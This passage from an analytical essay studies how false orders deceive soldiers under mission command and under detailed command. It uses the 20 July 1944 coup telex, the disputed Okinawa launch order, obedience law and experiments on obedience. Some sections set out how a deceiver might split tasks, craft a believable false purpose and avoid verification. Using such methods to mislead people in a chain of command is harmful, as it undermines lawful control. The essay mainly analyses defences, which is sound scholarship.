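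The independence assumption matters here too, because captains talk to each other, especially under mission command. Three of them may well learn over the radio that they are all closing roads on the same morning, so the deceiver needs one false purpose that explains all the tasks, or several that do not contradict each other. Under detailed command, the headquarters does most of the coordinating between companies, and an insider there can keep the companies' tasks separate while appearing to do his job. An outsider would find this much harder, since he would have to forge orders to several units and know what each had heard from the real headquarters.

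Some tasks will not look routine however finely the deceiver divides the operation. A sergeant ordered to arrest a minister will want to know why, even in an army that seldom explains its orders. For such tasks the deceiver must supply a false purpose under either style.

### What a believed purpose yields

A false order under mission command might read:

> Saboteurs in civilian cars are trying to reach the capital before noon. Your company will keep them from crossing the river at Marl.

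Under mission command, a deceiver can send one message with about four checkable facts and leave the captain to work out the rest. If members of parliament find the ford two kilometres to the south, a captain who believes the false order will send a platoon there, as a good officer did when the enemy tanks were real. He may also think of the railway bridge, which the deceiver has forgotten, and ask the neighbouring company to watch it. If his radio fails at nine, he will keep carrying out the order until noon.

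The captain under detailed command stays on the bridge while the cars drive through the ford. To stop them, the deceiver has to send a second false order, and a third if they try the railway bridge. The captain also reports every 30 minutes, and if the deceiver is an outsider, those reports reach a real headquarters that never sent a company to the bridge. Mission command can raise *G*, the deceiver's gain from an order that nobody recognises as false, and it also reduces how often he has to risk exposure.

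But the deceiver gets this help only if a captain who honestly pursues the false purpose will do what the deceiver wants. The captain who thinks he is protecting a field hospital's road has no reason to stop civilian cars, and will let the members of parliament through. The captain looking for saboteurs may check identity cards, find that his prisoners really are members of parliament, and give them an escort to the capital. His initiative would then defeat the deceiver, whereas a captain who literally followed an order to let no vehicle cross would have kept them waiting. A false purpose closer to the real aim prevents this, but it also makes the aim easier for the captain to guess.

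Deception planners have studied what makes a story believable, though mostly for use against enemy commanders. According to the principles in NATO doctrine, as listed by Ryan and Singer, a deception should be credible to its target, consistent with what else he knows, verifiable by his own sources in the time available, and executable. It should also build on something he already believes, since reinforcing a belief is easier than changing one. The same principles probably hold when the target is a subordinate, but nobody seems to have tested this.

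The hardest part of giving a false purpose is making it withstand verification. If the deceiver invents a hospital, he must either arrange one or hope that nobody goes to look. A vague purpose ("restore order in the area") would avoid this problem, but it gives a captain little to act on when he meets a ford that the order does not mention.

### The orders of 20 July 1944

The conspirators against Hitler took the details of their orders from real plans but gave a false reason for carrying them out. They worked from the Bendlerblock, a complex of army offices in Berlin where General Friedrich Olbricht ran the General Army Office. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg, who planted the bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, was chief of staff of the Reserve Army, the troops stationed at home.

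The conspirators were insiders, so they had to invent very little. *Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) recounts that Olbricht's office began the Valkyrie plans in the winter of 1941–42 as a way of raising reinforcements quickly, and later extended them to cover unrest at home. From 1943, military district commanders reported the strength and readiness of their Valkyrie units to Olbricht's staff every Friday. The plotters could work from these current figures, which the units had sent in good faith. In the formula's terms, their *q* for the military facts was close to 1, so no amount of military detail in their orders would have exposed them.

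The conspirators did have to invent a purpose, the story of a party coup after Hitler's death. The main text of their telex, available in English as German History in Documents and Images' *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group*, uses this story to justify transferring executive power to the army. The story suited them in one respect, because an officer who honestly set out to defeat a party coup would arrest party and SS leaders, as the conspirators wanted.

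The orders were also partly forged. Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben signed the telex as commander-in-chief of the armed forces, a post that only the conspirators had given him. Other orders went out in the name of General Friedrich Fromm, the commander of the Reserve Army (Heinemann 2020, *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs*). Fromm had refused to take part, and the conspirators had locked him in his office.

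#### The guard battalion

Major Remer's guard battalion received the alarm shortly after 16:00. At about 17:00 he briefed his company commanders, and soon afterwards the first troops left to seal off the government quarter. This was close to detailed command, because Hase, the city commandant, had attached a lieutenant colonel to Remer, and the briefing divided the streets among the companies on a map. The battalion was to let nobody in or out, not even a minister. Hase knew that such an order needed a reason. Heinemann reports that he considered Remer reliable as long as Remer believed the account of events that came with the order.

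Lieutenant Hans Wilhelm Hagen, a propaganda ministry official serving with the battalion, did not believe it for long. His report of October 1944, printed in *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli* (1955), gives his reasons. Remer had come back from Hase and announced that someone had tried to kill Hitler, that the situation was unclear, and that the armed forces had taken over the government. It bothered Hagen, a convinced Nazi, that the announcement named an institution when he expected it to name a leader. He also thought he had seen Field Marshal Walther von Brauchitsch, a retired commander of the army, driving through Berlin that afternoon in full uniform.

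Hagen asked Remer to release him from his orders so that he could find out more from Goebbels. He suggested that Remer carry out his instructions as they came in the meantime, to avoid suspicion. Hagen reached Goebbels at 17:25. Goebbels knew about the bomb but not about the coup, and thought Hagen's news impossible until Hagen pointed out a company of the battalion driving past the house. Remer arrived at 18:55 and still had doubts. Hitler settled them by telephone and gave him command of all army, navy and air force troops in Berlin.

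Hagen had reasons to make himself look perceptive. The regime had promoted him from lieutenant to captain for his part in the affair. His two grounds for suspicion are also weak, and he later wrote of the "supposed" Brauchitsch. But a less flattering source supports the main point. In a note of October 1944, printed with the report, Hitler's secretary Martin Bormann recorded a finding from a conspirator's trial that Remer had at first been inclined to carry out all his orders. According to the finding, Remer had spoken to Hase and other superiors three times, and went to Goebbels only when Hase allowed it. For roughly two hours, then, the battalion did as the conspirators wished, although at least one of its officers already thought the orders were treasonable.

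The way Hagen found out resembles mission command more than detailed command. He left his post on his own judgement, with the consent of a commander who trusted him, and admitted in his report that as a soldier he had acted against orders. But he could find out only because he happened to work for Goebbels and the conspirators had left Goebbels with a working telephone. An equally independent lieutenant without such a contact might have had the same suspicion and stayed at his roadblock.

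#### The military districts

The telex gave the district commanders much more freedom than Remer had. It made them responsible for law and order, with specific instructions to secure communications and neutralise the SD, the SS intelligence service. If officers take initiative when they believe in a purpose, these commanders should have done so. In Paris the army disarmed the SS and the Gestapo for several hours, and commanders in Vienna, Prague and Kassel carried out some of the orders, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944*. But the conspirators in Paris had prepared the arrests beforehand, so Paris is weak evidence of how officers will act on a false purpose alone.

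Most district commanders did very little. Heinemann explains that their staffs took time to decipher the messages, and the claim that Hitler was dead reached them together with radio reports that he was alive. Broad orders also made it easier to hold back. A commander ordered to hold a particular building at 18:00 has plainly disobeyed if he is not there, but one responsible for law and order can decide that waiting for news is the best way to maintain it. Discretion helps a deceiver when subordinates believe him, but when they doubt him it lets them do nothing without openly disobeying.

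The telex also failed verification. It contained few facts that could prove false, but one was Hitler's death, and from 17:00 anyone with a radio could hear that he had survived. The conspirators never gained control of the broadcasting stations. The formula counts a wrong grid reference and the false report of Hitler's death as one error each, which is a serious limitation when the order rests on a false purpose. An officer might overlook a wrong grid reference, but the orders had no justification if Hitler was alive.

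The later messages were also not fully consistent with the first. Jander quotes the end of the second, which required commanders to make the population aware of the break with the "despotic methods" of the previous rulers. An officer who believed he was defending Hitler's state against a clique of party leaders had reason to wonder about that phrase.

#### The staff in the Bendlerblock

The conspirators had also kept most of their own staff ignorant. This was sound by the standards of U.S. deception doctrine, which Ryan and Singer summarise as limiting the number of informed planners to those the plan needs. But it left the headquarters full of officers who had at first accepted the false purpose and then heard radio broadcasts contradict it all evening. At about 21:00 Lieutenant Colonel Franz Herber and several colleagues demanded an explanation from Olbricht, who could not give them a coherent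 one. They armed themselves, and shooting broke out in the corridors at around 22:30. Herber's group freed Fromm and arrested the conspirators, and Fromm had the leaders shot that night.

Remer's men reached the courtyard shortly before midnight, in time to provide the firing squad. They had taken about five hours, although Goebbels's house was about ten minutes' walk away, and Heinemann concludes that Nazi propaganda greatly exaggerated Remer's part in ending the coup. The delay also suggests that a broad order may not produce much initiative, since Remer had a genuine instruction from Hitler to put down the revolt, the authority to use every soldier in Berlin, and a reason he believed.

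The outcome depended more on Hitler's survival than on command style. Stauffenberg had always maintained that the army would not move against Hitler while he lived, and Heinemann thinks the evening proved him right. It is harder to say what the same orders would have achieved if the bomb had killed Hitler. Hagen would still have disliked the wording, and Herber would still have asked questions. But the radio would have confirmed Hitler's death, the most important fact in the telex, and the district commanders would have had less reason to wait.

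## How subordinates question, confirm or refuse an order

A captain who suspects an order can ask what it means, explain to his commander how he plans to carry it out, rehearse it with other units, call somebody else, wait, do something different, or refuse. On 20 July 1944, for example, Hagen asked permission to make inquiries, most district commanders waited, and Herber's group demanded an explanation and then armed themselves. The responses open to a captain depend partly on the style of command he is used to.

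### What each style makes normal

The table shows what mission command and detailed command imply for the captain at Marl. Its entries follow from how the manuals define the two styles. Nobody seems to have counted how often soldiers under either style question, confirm or refuse orders.

| Response | Under mission command | Under detailed command |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | Normal, including "why?" | Normal for times and places, but "why?" can sound insolent |
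| Back-brief | Normal, since the captain chose the method | Often just a repetition of the order |
| Rehearse | Normal if there is time | Normal for complicated plans |
| Call another headquarters or unit | Normal with neighbours, awkward above the commander | Awkward with anyone, since headquarters does the coordinating |
| Delay | Easy to justify if the captain sets the timing | Obvious at the next report |
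| Deviate from the task | Acceptable if it serves the purpose | Punishable unless headquarters agrees |
| Refuse | Costly | Costly |

In a back-brief, a subordinate explains to the commander how he understands the order and plans to carry it out. The short version of the Marl order ends with a request for one: "Tell me tonight how you mean to do it." Commanders use back-briefs to catch misunderstandings, but back-briefs can also expose false orders. If the order is a forgery, the battalion commander hears a plan for a mission he never assigned. If a staff officer has slipped an extra task into a genuine order, the commander may notice when the captain says he will turn the ambulances back at eight.

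If the staff officer has instead deceived the commander about the enemy, the commander will approve the captain's plan because it fits what he believes. If the commander is lying, the back-brief helps him by showing how far the captain believes the story and which parts need repair.

A captain under detailed command speaks to headquarters more often, but mostly about where his platoons are. He may also read the order back word for word, which confirms that he heard it correctly but not that it is genuine.

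In a rehearsal, several leaders gather over a map or a model of the ground, and each describes what his unit will do. If a deceiver has divided an operation into innocent-looking parts, the captain who is to guard the level crossing will hear that a second company is closing the bridge and a third is holding up traffic. This gives the deceiver a good reason to leave no time for rehearsal. Real emergencies leave no time for it either, so haste alone is a poor sign of a false order.

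### Whom to call

Subordinates can confirm a suspicious order through an independent channel, one that the sender of a false order does not control. A captain who suspects a forgery can call battalion headquarters on a number or frequency he already had, because a number given in the message may connect him to the forger.

That call does not expose a tainted order, so the captain has to check the information the commander relied on, for example by radioing the patrol that is supposed to have seen the tanks. If the commander is lying, the captain needs to speak to somebody above the commander or outside the chain of command, as Remer did when he spoke to Hitler by telephone.

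A second headquarters is not an independent source if it got its information from the first. If the brigade knows about the tanks only from the battalion's report, its confirmation adds no evidence, though the captain will probably be reassured that two headquarters agree.

Even if the battalion answers truthfully, its confirmation may do little to reduce the risk that an order is false. In the invented example of 100,000 orders, 2,048 looked odd to a captain who knew the purpose, and 50 of those were false. Suppose that 25 of the 50 were forgeries and the other 25 originated inside battalion headquarters. If the captain queries every odd-looking order, and the battalion disowns the forgeries and confirms the rest, 25 of the 2,023 confirmed orders are still false. The risk falls from 2.4% before confirmation to 1.2% after it. If 45 of the 50 originated inside headquarters, the risk after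 confirmation is 2.2%.

### Contact against discretion

Detailed command gives a captain many chances to confirm an order with headquarters, but these help little if the deceiver works there. Mission command trains him to act when he cannot reach headquarters, so he will confirm fewer orders. He can, however, justify departing from an order that does not serve its purpose.

Write *f* for the share of false orders that are forgeries, *r* for the chance that the captain checks with headquarters, and *d* for the chance that he departs from a task because it conflicts with the purpose he knows. If a check exposes every forgery and no other kind of false order, the chance that a false order fails at his bridge is

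*rf* + (1 − *rf*) × *d*

In an invented example, a captain under detailed command checks 80% of the time and departs from the task 5% of the time, while a captain under mission command checks 30% of the time and departs 25% of the time. If 90% of false orders are forgeries, 73% of false orders fail under detailed command and 45% under mission command. If only 10% are forgeries, 13% fail under detailed command and 27% under mission command. The same share fails under both styles when about 37% are forgeries.

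A captain who departs from his task may defeat a false order without discovering that it is false. He keeps the road open for the hospital and reports this to headquarters, which must then work out why he was told to close it. This works only if the purpose he knows is genuine. If the deceiver has supplied the purpose as well, *d* falls towards zero, and a captain who seldom calls headquarters has little protection left.

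### Disciplined disobedience

General Mark Milley, then chief of staff of the U.S. Army, called this permission to depart from orders "disciplined disobedience." *Future warfare requires 'disciplined disobedience,' Army chief says* (Lopez, 2017) reports a talk in which he described a future war where scattered units are often out of contact with their superiors. Junior leaders would then need to know when to disobey a specific task to achieve its purpose. In his example, a commander orders an officer to seize Hill 101 and tells him that the purpose is to destroy the enemy. The officer sees that the enemy is on Hill 102, so he takes that hill instead. Milley added that the officer "shouldn't have to call back" for permission.

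Milley insisted that disobedience must serve a higher purpose and that commanders must state the purpose with the order. He also complained that the Army in practice specified everything a subordinate had to do.

This permission helps against a false task within a genuine purpose, such as an order to close the road on which the hospital depends, but not against a false purpose, because the officer uses the purpose to decide whether to disobey. Suppose a forger sent the order about Hill 101, and the troops on Hill 102 belong to a friendly brigade. An officer who followed the task literally would occupy an empty hill, while one who used disciplined disobedience would attack his own side. Since he doesn't have to call back, he might not learn of the mistake until the shooting started.

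Junior officers may also doubt that the permission is real. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Captain Ryan Scott, an artillery officer who taught at the academy, discussed a similar speech that Milley gave in 2016. He reported a saying among his peers, "do what you feel your rank can handle", and blamed this attitude on a rating system that limits how many subordinates a commander can mark as the best. If his impression of the officers he knew holds more widely, some captains in an army that professes mission command will weigh a departure from orders much as they would under detailed command.

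### Three grounds for disobedience

Andrew Milburn, a retired U.S. Marine colonel, would let officers go further than Milley's example does. In *When Not to Obey Orders*, Milburn (2019) describes several orders he disobeyed. As a lieutenant in Mogadishu, he had his platoon hand out food in a district that a warlord's militia had cut off, although his orders were to give the population nothing. As a colonel in Iraq, he let teams on the ground fire on Islamic State positions without a general's approval, which a directive required. In each case he either had no time to explain or did not expect his superiors to understand.

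Milburn argues that mission command, followed to its logical conclusion, will sometimes require an officer to "divine" the higher purpose and perhaps redefine the mission. Such an officer could reject a false purpose, which the officer Milley describes has no authority to do, but he could also reject a genuine purpose that he disliked.

Cohn, Margulies and Robinson (2019), in *What Discord Follows*, replied that Milburn had run together three different grounds for disobedience:

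- **Mission.** The order would defeat its own purpose. They find this the least troubling ground, and expect an officer who disobeys for this reason to suffer few consequences, provided he really understands the mission.
- **Morality.** The order is lawful but violates the officer's conscience. They accept that there is a point at which he should refuse, but find it hard to say where, and warn that refusal may end his career.
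- **Political order.** The officer believes that the order serves a wrong policy or harms the national interest. They reject active disobedience on this ground because those decisions belong to elected civilians. They point out that officers who thought themselves the best guardians of the public interest have often made coups.

A suspected false order does not fit neatly under any of the three. A captain who thinks that the Marl roadblock is meant to stop a vote in parliament doubts that his government gave the order, so he is not overruling it by refusing. His refusal protects civilian control of the army if he is right, but if he is wrong, he has blocked a lawful operation because of his own theory about national politics, which is close to what Cohn and colleagues fear. Observers could not tell which he had done until someone established who gave the order and why. He therefore has a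 strong reason to seek independent confirmation before he refuses, if there is time to do so before the harm occurs.

An officer who believes he must save the constitution from politicians may also be an easy target, because a deceiver can tell him that the constitution needs saving immediately.

### Why a false order can pass the legal test

U.S. troops must obey lawful orders and refuse "manifestly unlawful" ones. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) collects the relevant rules. A court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a subordinate who disobeys it risks punishment. The inference does not cover a clearly illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can plead that he was obeying orders unless he knew it was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would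 have known.

A U.S. military court used the same phrase when it rejected this defence in a case over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, as Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* recounts. The Defense Department's manual on the law of war gives orders to fire on the shipwrecked or kill helpless prisoners as examples of clearly illegal ones. But under the manual, subordinates need not screen orders for questionable points of law, and may presume them lawful unless they have specific knowledge that an order is unlawful.

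A false order can easily pass this test. "Hold the Marl bridge and let no vehicle cross" is the kind of order that soldiers receive on exercises. The act is not obviously criminal, and the deceiver has hidden the purpose that would make it so. The deceiver can also add a legal justification. Ghiotto (2025) examines how a U.S. president might defend an order to kill a political rival, and concludes that a claimed legal basis gives such an order "the gloss of lawfulness". He argues that troops lack the tools to see through it. An order to block a bridge would need much less justification to seem lawful than an order to kill.

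U.S. law takes some account of an order's purpose. A lawful order must have a valid military purpose, as the Navy-Marine Corps appeals court repeated in *United States v. Hayes* (2025). A soldier who disobeys an order that serves only a private end commits no offence under the article on disobeying a superior officer. It seems that a court also could not convict him under that article for disobeying a forged order, because the prosecution must prove that the order came from his superior. A captain who refused a false order might therefore avoid conviction once the facts came out.

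A subordinate has to decide on the spot, though a judge would rule on the order months later. He must comply immediately unless the order expressly or implicitly allows delay. The maximum penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer is five years' confinement in peacetime and death in time of war. The offence requires intentional defiance, so asking a quick question before complying should be safe. If he is still unsure after asking, obeying is usually safer for him personally, because the law excuses obeying an order he honestly mistook for lawful more readily than disobeying one he honestly mistook for false.

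Nohle (2026), in *Reforming Military Obedience*, criticises a related gap. Soldiers may consider whether an order violates the rules that protect human dignity, but not whether the government had the authority to use force at all, and U.S. courts do not let them test that question by disobeying. She proposes a right to refuse orders that soldiers "honestly and reasonably believe" exceed the legal powers of the person giving them. If lawmakers adopted this, a captain who wrongly but reasonably suspected a plot against parliament would have some protection, though he would still have to suspect the plot first.

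### What American troops told a survey

In Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst's Human Security Lab describe their survey of 818 active-duty U.S. troops, conducted between 13 and 30 June 2025. Of those surveyed, 9% said they would "obey any order", another 9% did not know, and 2% had no comment. When asked what an unlawful order would look like, 26% gave harming civilians as an example, the most common answer.

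Fewer troops said they would disobey when they read specific cases. Between a third and a half were willing to refuse an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Of those who answered the nuclear question first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who first answered a question about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points.

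These answers concern imagined situations. UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* reports that Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls whether troops would actually disobey "a murkier question". The effect of question order is the most useful finding here. If a few minutes' thought about unlawful orders can change the answers this much, soldiers who have thought about false orders beforehand may be quicker to check one, though this is untested.

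The scenarios the researchers describe all involve openly terrible acts. The published results do not show whether respondents would notice that an ordinary-looking order served someone else's purpose, whom they would call to confirm it, or how long they would spend doing so. They also do not distinguish troops used to mission command from those used to detailed command. The survey is therefore evidence about refusal by soldiers who know what they are taking part in, and a false order hides that from them.

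Some respondents said they would confront their superiors. Others imagined asking questions, creating diversions, going absent without leave or "becoming violently ill". A soldier who falls ill avoids taking part but warns nobody, so his replacement gets the same order with no hint that anyone doubted it.

Some troops also look for advice outside the chain of command. In January 2026, The New Republic's *Military Officials Freaked Out After Trump's First Boat Strike* reported that service members had been calling the GI Rights Hotline, a counselling service, since late September with doubts about U.S. strikes on boats in the Caribbean. The hotline referred callers to the Orders Project, which had heard from no officers involved in the strikes. Its representative thought that people were too frightened to call. The *Illegal Orders FAQ* (2025) from the Military Law Task Force, a group of lawyers,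 recommends that troops plan ahead, because commanders expect immediate obedience, and that they avoid military devices when they contact a lawyer. An outside lawyer is independent of whoever sends a false order and can advise a captain on whether an order to close a bridge is lawful, but cannot tell who issued it.

### German law and Major Pfaff

West Germany rewrote its law on military obedience in the 1950s in response to Nazi crimes. A superior may give orders only for official purposes and within the law. A soldier must refuse to commit a crime, and need not obey an order that obviously has no official purpose, such as cleaning the superior's boots in ordinary circumstances. An instruction from someone who is not his superior is not legally an order.

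In principle, this invalidates many false orders, since a forger is not a superior and a coup serves no official purpose. In practice, the word "obviously" limits the protection. Soldiers are not expected to investigate whether a plausible official purpose exists, so the captain who hears that saboteurs are driving towards the capital would have no ground to refuse. The difference from American law, which requires a valid military purpose, is smaller than it first appears.

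Germany's rule on conflicting orders is more useful against a false order. A soldier who receives an order that contradicts an earlier one must tell the superior who gave the newer order, and that superior decides which to follow. If the newer order keeps him from carrying out the earlier one, he must inform the first superior as soon as possible. Suppose the battalion tells the captain at Marl to keep the road open, and a forger posing as a brigade officer then tells him to close it. The forger will insist, and the captain will close the road. But the rule then requires him to report this to the battalion, a call he might otherwise find awkward, and the battalion can discover that the brigade never sent the order.

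In January 2021, a German military court also considered the case of a soldier who had obeyed someone without authority over him and driven into a closed part of a training area (*Einfahren in einen für den Verkehr gesperrten Bereich eines Truppenübungsplatzes*, Gesetze Bayern, 2021). It held that a soldier is not at fault if he unavoidably mistakes an instruction for a binding order from a superior. The Federal Administrative Court set the judgment aside in 2022, so it is weak legal support for excusing soldiers who obey an impostor.

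The best-known German refusal, by Major Florian Pfaff, concerned a genuine order. According to Narr's *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden* (2006), Pfaff twice refused orders on a military software project in April 2003, citing his conscience. He could get no guarantee that the software would not support the war in Iraq, which he considered illegal. Deutsche Welle's *Court Backs Soldier's Anti-Iraq War Stance* reports that a military court demoted him to captain in February 2004, but the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him on appeal on 21 June 2005. In *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*, the legal scholar Timo Hebeler calls the ruling the first to accept that an official order may not bind a soldier whose freedom of conscience it violates. Under American law, by contrast, conscience explicitly does not excuse disobeying an otherwise lawful order.

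The German defence ministry did not welcome the ruling. Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* quotes the ministry's view that professional soldiers accept narrower limits than other people when they volunteer. Pfaff's case also suggests how much a soldier needs to know before he can use a right of refusal. Pfaff knew what he was working on, which war it might support and what he thought of that war, whereas the captain at Marl knows only that cars are coming. Pfaff also worked on software, so a dispute about its purpose could continue without anyone missing a deadline in battle.

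### A disputed launch order on Okinawa, October 1962

Nuclear weapons crews work under an extreme form of detailed command, in which a script tells them how to authenticate a launch order and what to do next. In a disputed story from the Cuban missile crisis, a crew on the Japanese island of Okinawa received a launch order by mistake. An order sent by mistake is not a false order as defined here, but the crew faced a similar problem because the order was properly authenticated and still wrong.

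The story comes mainly from John Bordne, a former U.S. Air Force airman, and gained wide attention through Tovish's *The Okinawa missiles of October* (2015) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Captain William Bassett was the senior field officer on a shift responsible for 32 nuclear cruise missiles, according to The Intercept's *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015). In Bordne's account, a coded message arrived by radio, and its parts matched the crew's codes, including one in the captain's sealed pouch. The match cleared Bassett to open an envelope containing the launch keys and target information, according to World Beyond War's reprint of Tovish's article. He and his crew held off launching after they saw the target list.

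Bassett telephoned for confirmation, and the major who had sent the order repeated it. A lieutenant at another site, whose targets were all in Russia, did not accept that Bassett could override the major and ordered his crew to go ahead. *The Okinawa missiles of October*, a post on the blog Behind the Black, singled this out as the most frightening part. Bassett told the site's other launch officer to stop the lieutenant. According to Bordne, Bassett then telephoned again and demanded that the major either raise the alert to its highest level or order the crews to stand down. The major broadcast an order to stand down, and no missile left the island.

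Several Air Force missileers deny that any of this happened, as Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near-launch* reported in December 2015. The *Bulletin* then added a note to the article describing their objections as substantive and the account as unconfirmed. Bordne stood by his story. Bassett had died by then and could not confirm or deny it. At least one other veteran told Japanese reporters about a mistaken launch order, which gives Bordne's account some support, but Bordne heard only one side of the telephone call. The case is too uncertain to show what launch crews do when they doubt an order.

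The reported procedure still illustrates a weakness of scripted checks. Matching codes would have shown Bassett that the message came through the authorised system, but not that anyone with the authority to start a nuclear war had decided to do so. If the story is true, his first telephone call did not help either, because the major repeated the order. A second call to the same major ended the incident. A sender who has made a mistake may correct it when challenged, but a deceiver could have insisted on the launch.

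## How obedience and trust affect suspicion

In Bordne's account of Okinawa, two officers under the same procedures reacted differently to the same launch order. Mission command gives subordinates more practice judging for themselves than detailed command does, so it might also make them more willing to question an order. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea on students, officer cadets, privates and nurses. None of their experiments compared styles of command, and only the hospital experiments used an impostor.

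### Orders and the feeling of responsibility

Someone who acts on orders may feel that the act is not quite his own, and may then have less reason to ask whether it is right. The sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of one's actions and their effects. People tend to give self-flattering answers when asked about it, so researchers often measure it through time perception. People who press a key voluntarily judge the gap between the keypress and a resulting tone to be shorter than people whose finger moves involuntarily. A longer estimate therefore implies a weaker sense of agency.

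In *Only giving orders*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) used this measure to test whether the feeling passes from the person who obeys to the person who commands. They tested 36 women in groups of three, with each woman taking a turn as commander, agent and "victim". The agent could press a key that gave the victim a painful electric shock and earned the agent five cents, or a key that did neither. For 60 trials the agent chose freely while the commander watched. For another 60 the commander decided, and each shock earned both of them five cents.

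Agents estimated the gap at 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 487 when they followed orders. Commanders' estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders (477) or only watched (475). By this measure, agents felt less like the author of a shock when someone else ordered it, but commanders felt no more like its author when they gave the order than when they watched. But participants rated their own responsibility at 89% when they chose freely as agents, 41% when they obeyed and 81.5% when they commanded.

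If the time estimates are the better guide, tainted orders may get past two people who each leave the checking to the other. A colonel might sign an order that a staff officer has slanted, and the captain might carry it out, assuming the colonel has thought about it. The ratings make this less likely, since the commanders accepted most of the responsibility when the researchers asked. A colonel also has to answer to a general for his orders, while the women in the study only earned a few extra euros.

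### Cadets, lieutenants and privates

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome*, ran a similar experiment on Belgian soldiers. They first compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students, all men. Participants worked in pairs and took turns as agent and victim. This time an experimenter stood next to the agent and ordered him to press a particular key on each trial.

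The researchers put the time estimates on a standard scale, where zero is a person's own average and a lower score means a stronger sense of agency. The civilians scored −0.17 when they chose freely and +0.11 when they obeyed. The cadets' scores did not differ reliably between the two conditions, because their free-choice score (−0.03) was much closer to zero than the civilians'. The cadets seemed to have a weaker sense of agency than the civilians even when they chose freely.

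Half of the participants took orders from a senior captain in uniform and half from a scientist in civilian clothes, and this made no difference to the results. A uniform like the one that helped Wilhelm Voigt in Köpenick may matter more when people are deciding whether a stranger has any right to give them orders. In this experiment, both men obviously had the right to run it.

The second experiment compared three groups of soldiers. The senior cadets had trained as officers for about five years and reached the rank of lieutenant. The privates had served for about as long, but their job was mostly to carry out orders. The researchers also recorded the brain's electrical response to the tone, which they treat as a measure of how fully a person processes the result of their action. The table gives the size of that response in microvolts.

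| Group | Men analysed | Stronger sense of agency when choosing freely? | Brain response, free choice | Brain response, under orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year cadets | 28 | No reliable difference | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Senior cadets | 30 | Yes | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Privates | 27 | No reliable difference | 7.8 | 6.9 |

The senior cadets had a sense of agency similar to that of the civilians in the first experiment, and their brains responded to the tone as strongly when they followed orders as when they chose for themselves. Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training teaches cadets to take responsibility for their actions, and so restores the sense of agency that life in a hierarchy weakens. If so, an army that wants its corporals to have it would need to train them for it too.

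The experiments cannot show that training caused the difference, because the researchers measured different men once each instead of following the same men through their careers. The senior cadets might have felt more agency before they joined, and cadets who did not might have dropped out. The researchers compared first-year cadets who later left with those who stayed, and the ones who stayed had a weaker sense of agency, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. But the privates and senior cadets also differed in education and in the work the army had chosen them for. Privates needed only an elementary school certificate, while the senior cadets had master's degrees.

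The results for first-year cadets could also mean that an army loses some of the people most inclined to question an order, if those with a strong sense of agency are more likely to leave. This is speculative, since most cadets who leave probably do so for other reasons.

The senior cadets also showed a stronger sense of agency only when they chose freely. When they obeyed orders, their brain responses differed from those of the other groups, but their time estimates did not differ reliably. It is unclear which measure is more closely related to suspicion. Almost nobody refused an order in either experiment, so the researchers could not test whether people with a strong sense of agency resist more.

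### Cadets who could refuse

In pilot studies for *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues, 2025), nobody refused instructions in the brain scanner, because people thought refusing would spoil the research. The researchers therefore got participants to refuse by telling them that they did not have to follow the instructions and that the decision was theirs.

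One study compared 53 third- and fourth-year Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians who had done the same task earlier in the same scanner. Each participant watched live video of a stranger's hand. In each of two runs, a recorded voice ordered a shock on 80 trials and no shock on 40. The stranger worked for the researchers, who had secretly reduced the shocks to a painless twitch.

The cadets followed their instructions more closely than the civilians did, though every cadet refused at least once. In the two runs, 62% and 66% of the cadets refused on at least a tenth of the trials, compared with 75% and 71% of the civilians. Five civilians often gave shocks when the voice had told them not to, which no cadet did.

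The difference between the groups is modest, and military life may explain only part of it. Belgian cadets are not allowed to earn extra money in working hours, so their payments went to a charity of their choice, which could have made it easier to justify a shock. The civilians also included more women (33 of 56, against 22 of 54 cadets recruited). The sentence giving permission to refuse seems to have made a bigger difference than being a cadet, since refusals were rare without it, but this is only suggestive because the comparison is with pilot studies and earlier experiments. If it holds outside the scanner, a commander who tells his captains that he expects them to question odd orders may achieve more than one who assumes they know it.

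Cadets with shorter time estimates, and so a stronger sense of agency, refused more often (a correlation of −0.43, or −0.29 when the researchers scored the estimates differently). Civilians showed a similar pattern. This fits the idea that people who feel responsible question more. However, there is weak statistical evidence that participants' estimates were longer when they refused than when they obeyed, especially among the cadets, which might mean that refusing felt less like their own act.

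The cadets' feelings predicted refusal better. Those who refused more also reported more guilt and more sorrow for the victim, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.65, a stronger link than among civilians. In the scans, the two groups used largely the same brain regions, but refusal in cadets was more closely linked to activity in areas associated with emotion and with understanding other people.

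A false order can keep such feelings from arising. The captain at the Marl roadblock sees cars turning round, not a twitching hand. He has no reason to feel sorry for the drivers unless he learns who they are and why they need to cross. Like the survey of American troops, these experiments measured willingness to disobey among people who knew what the orders meant.

### A stranger telephones a nurse

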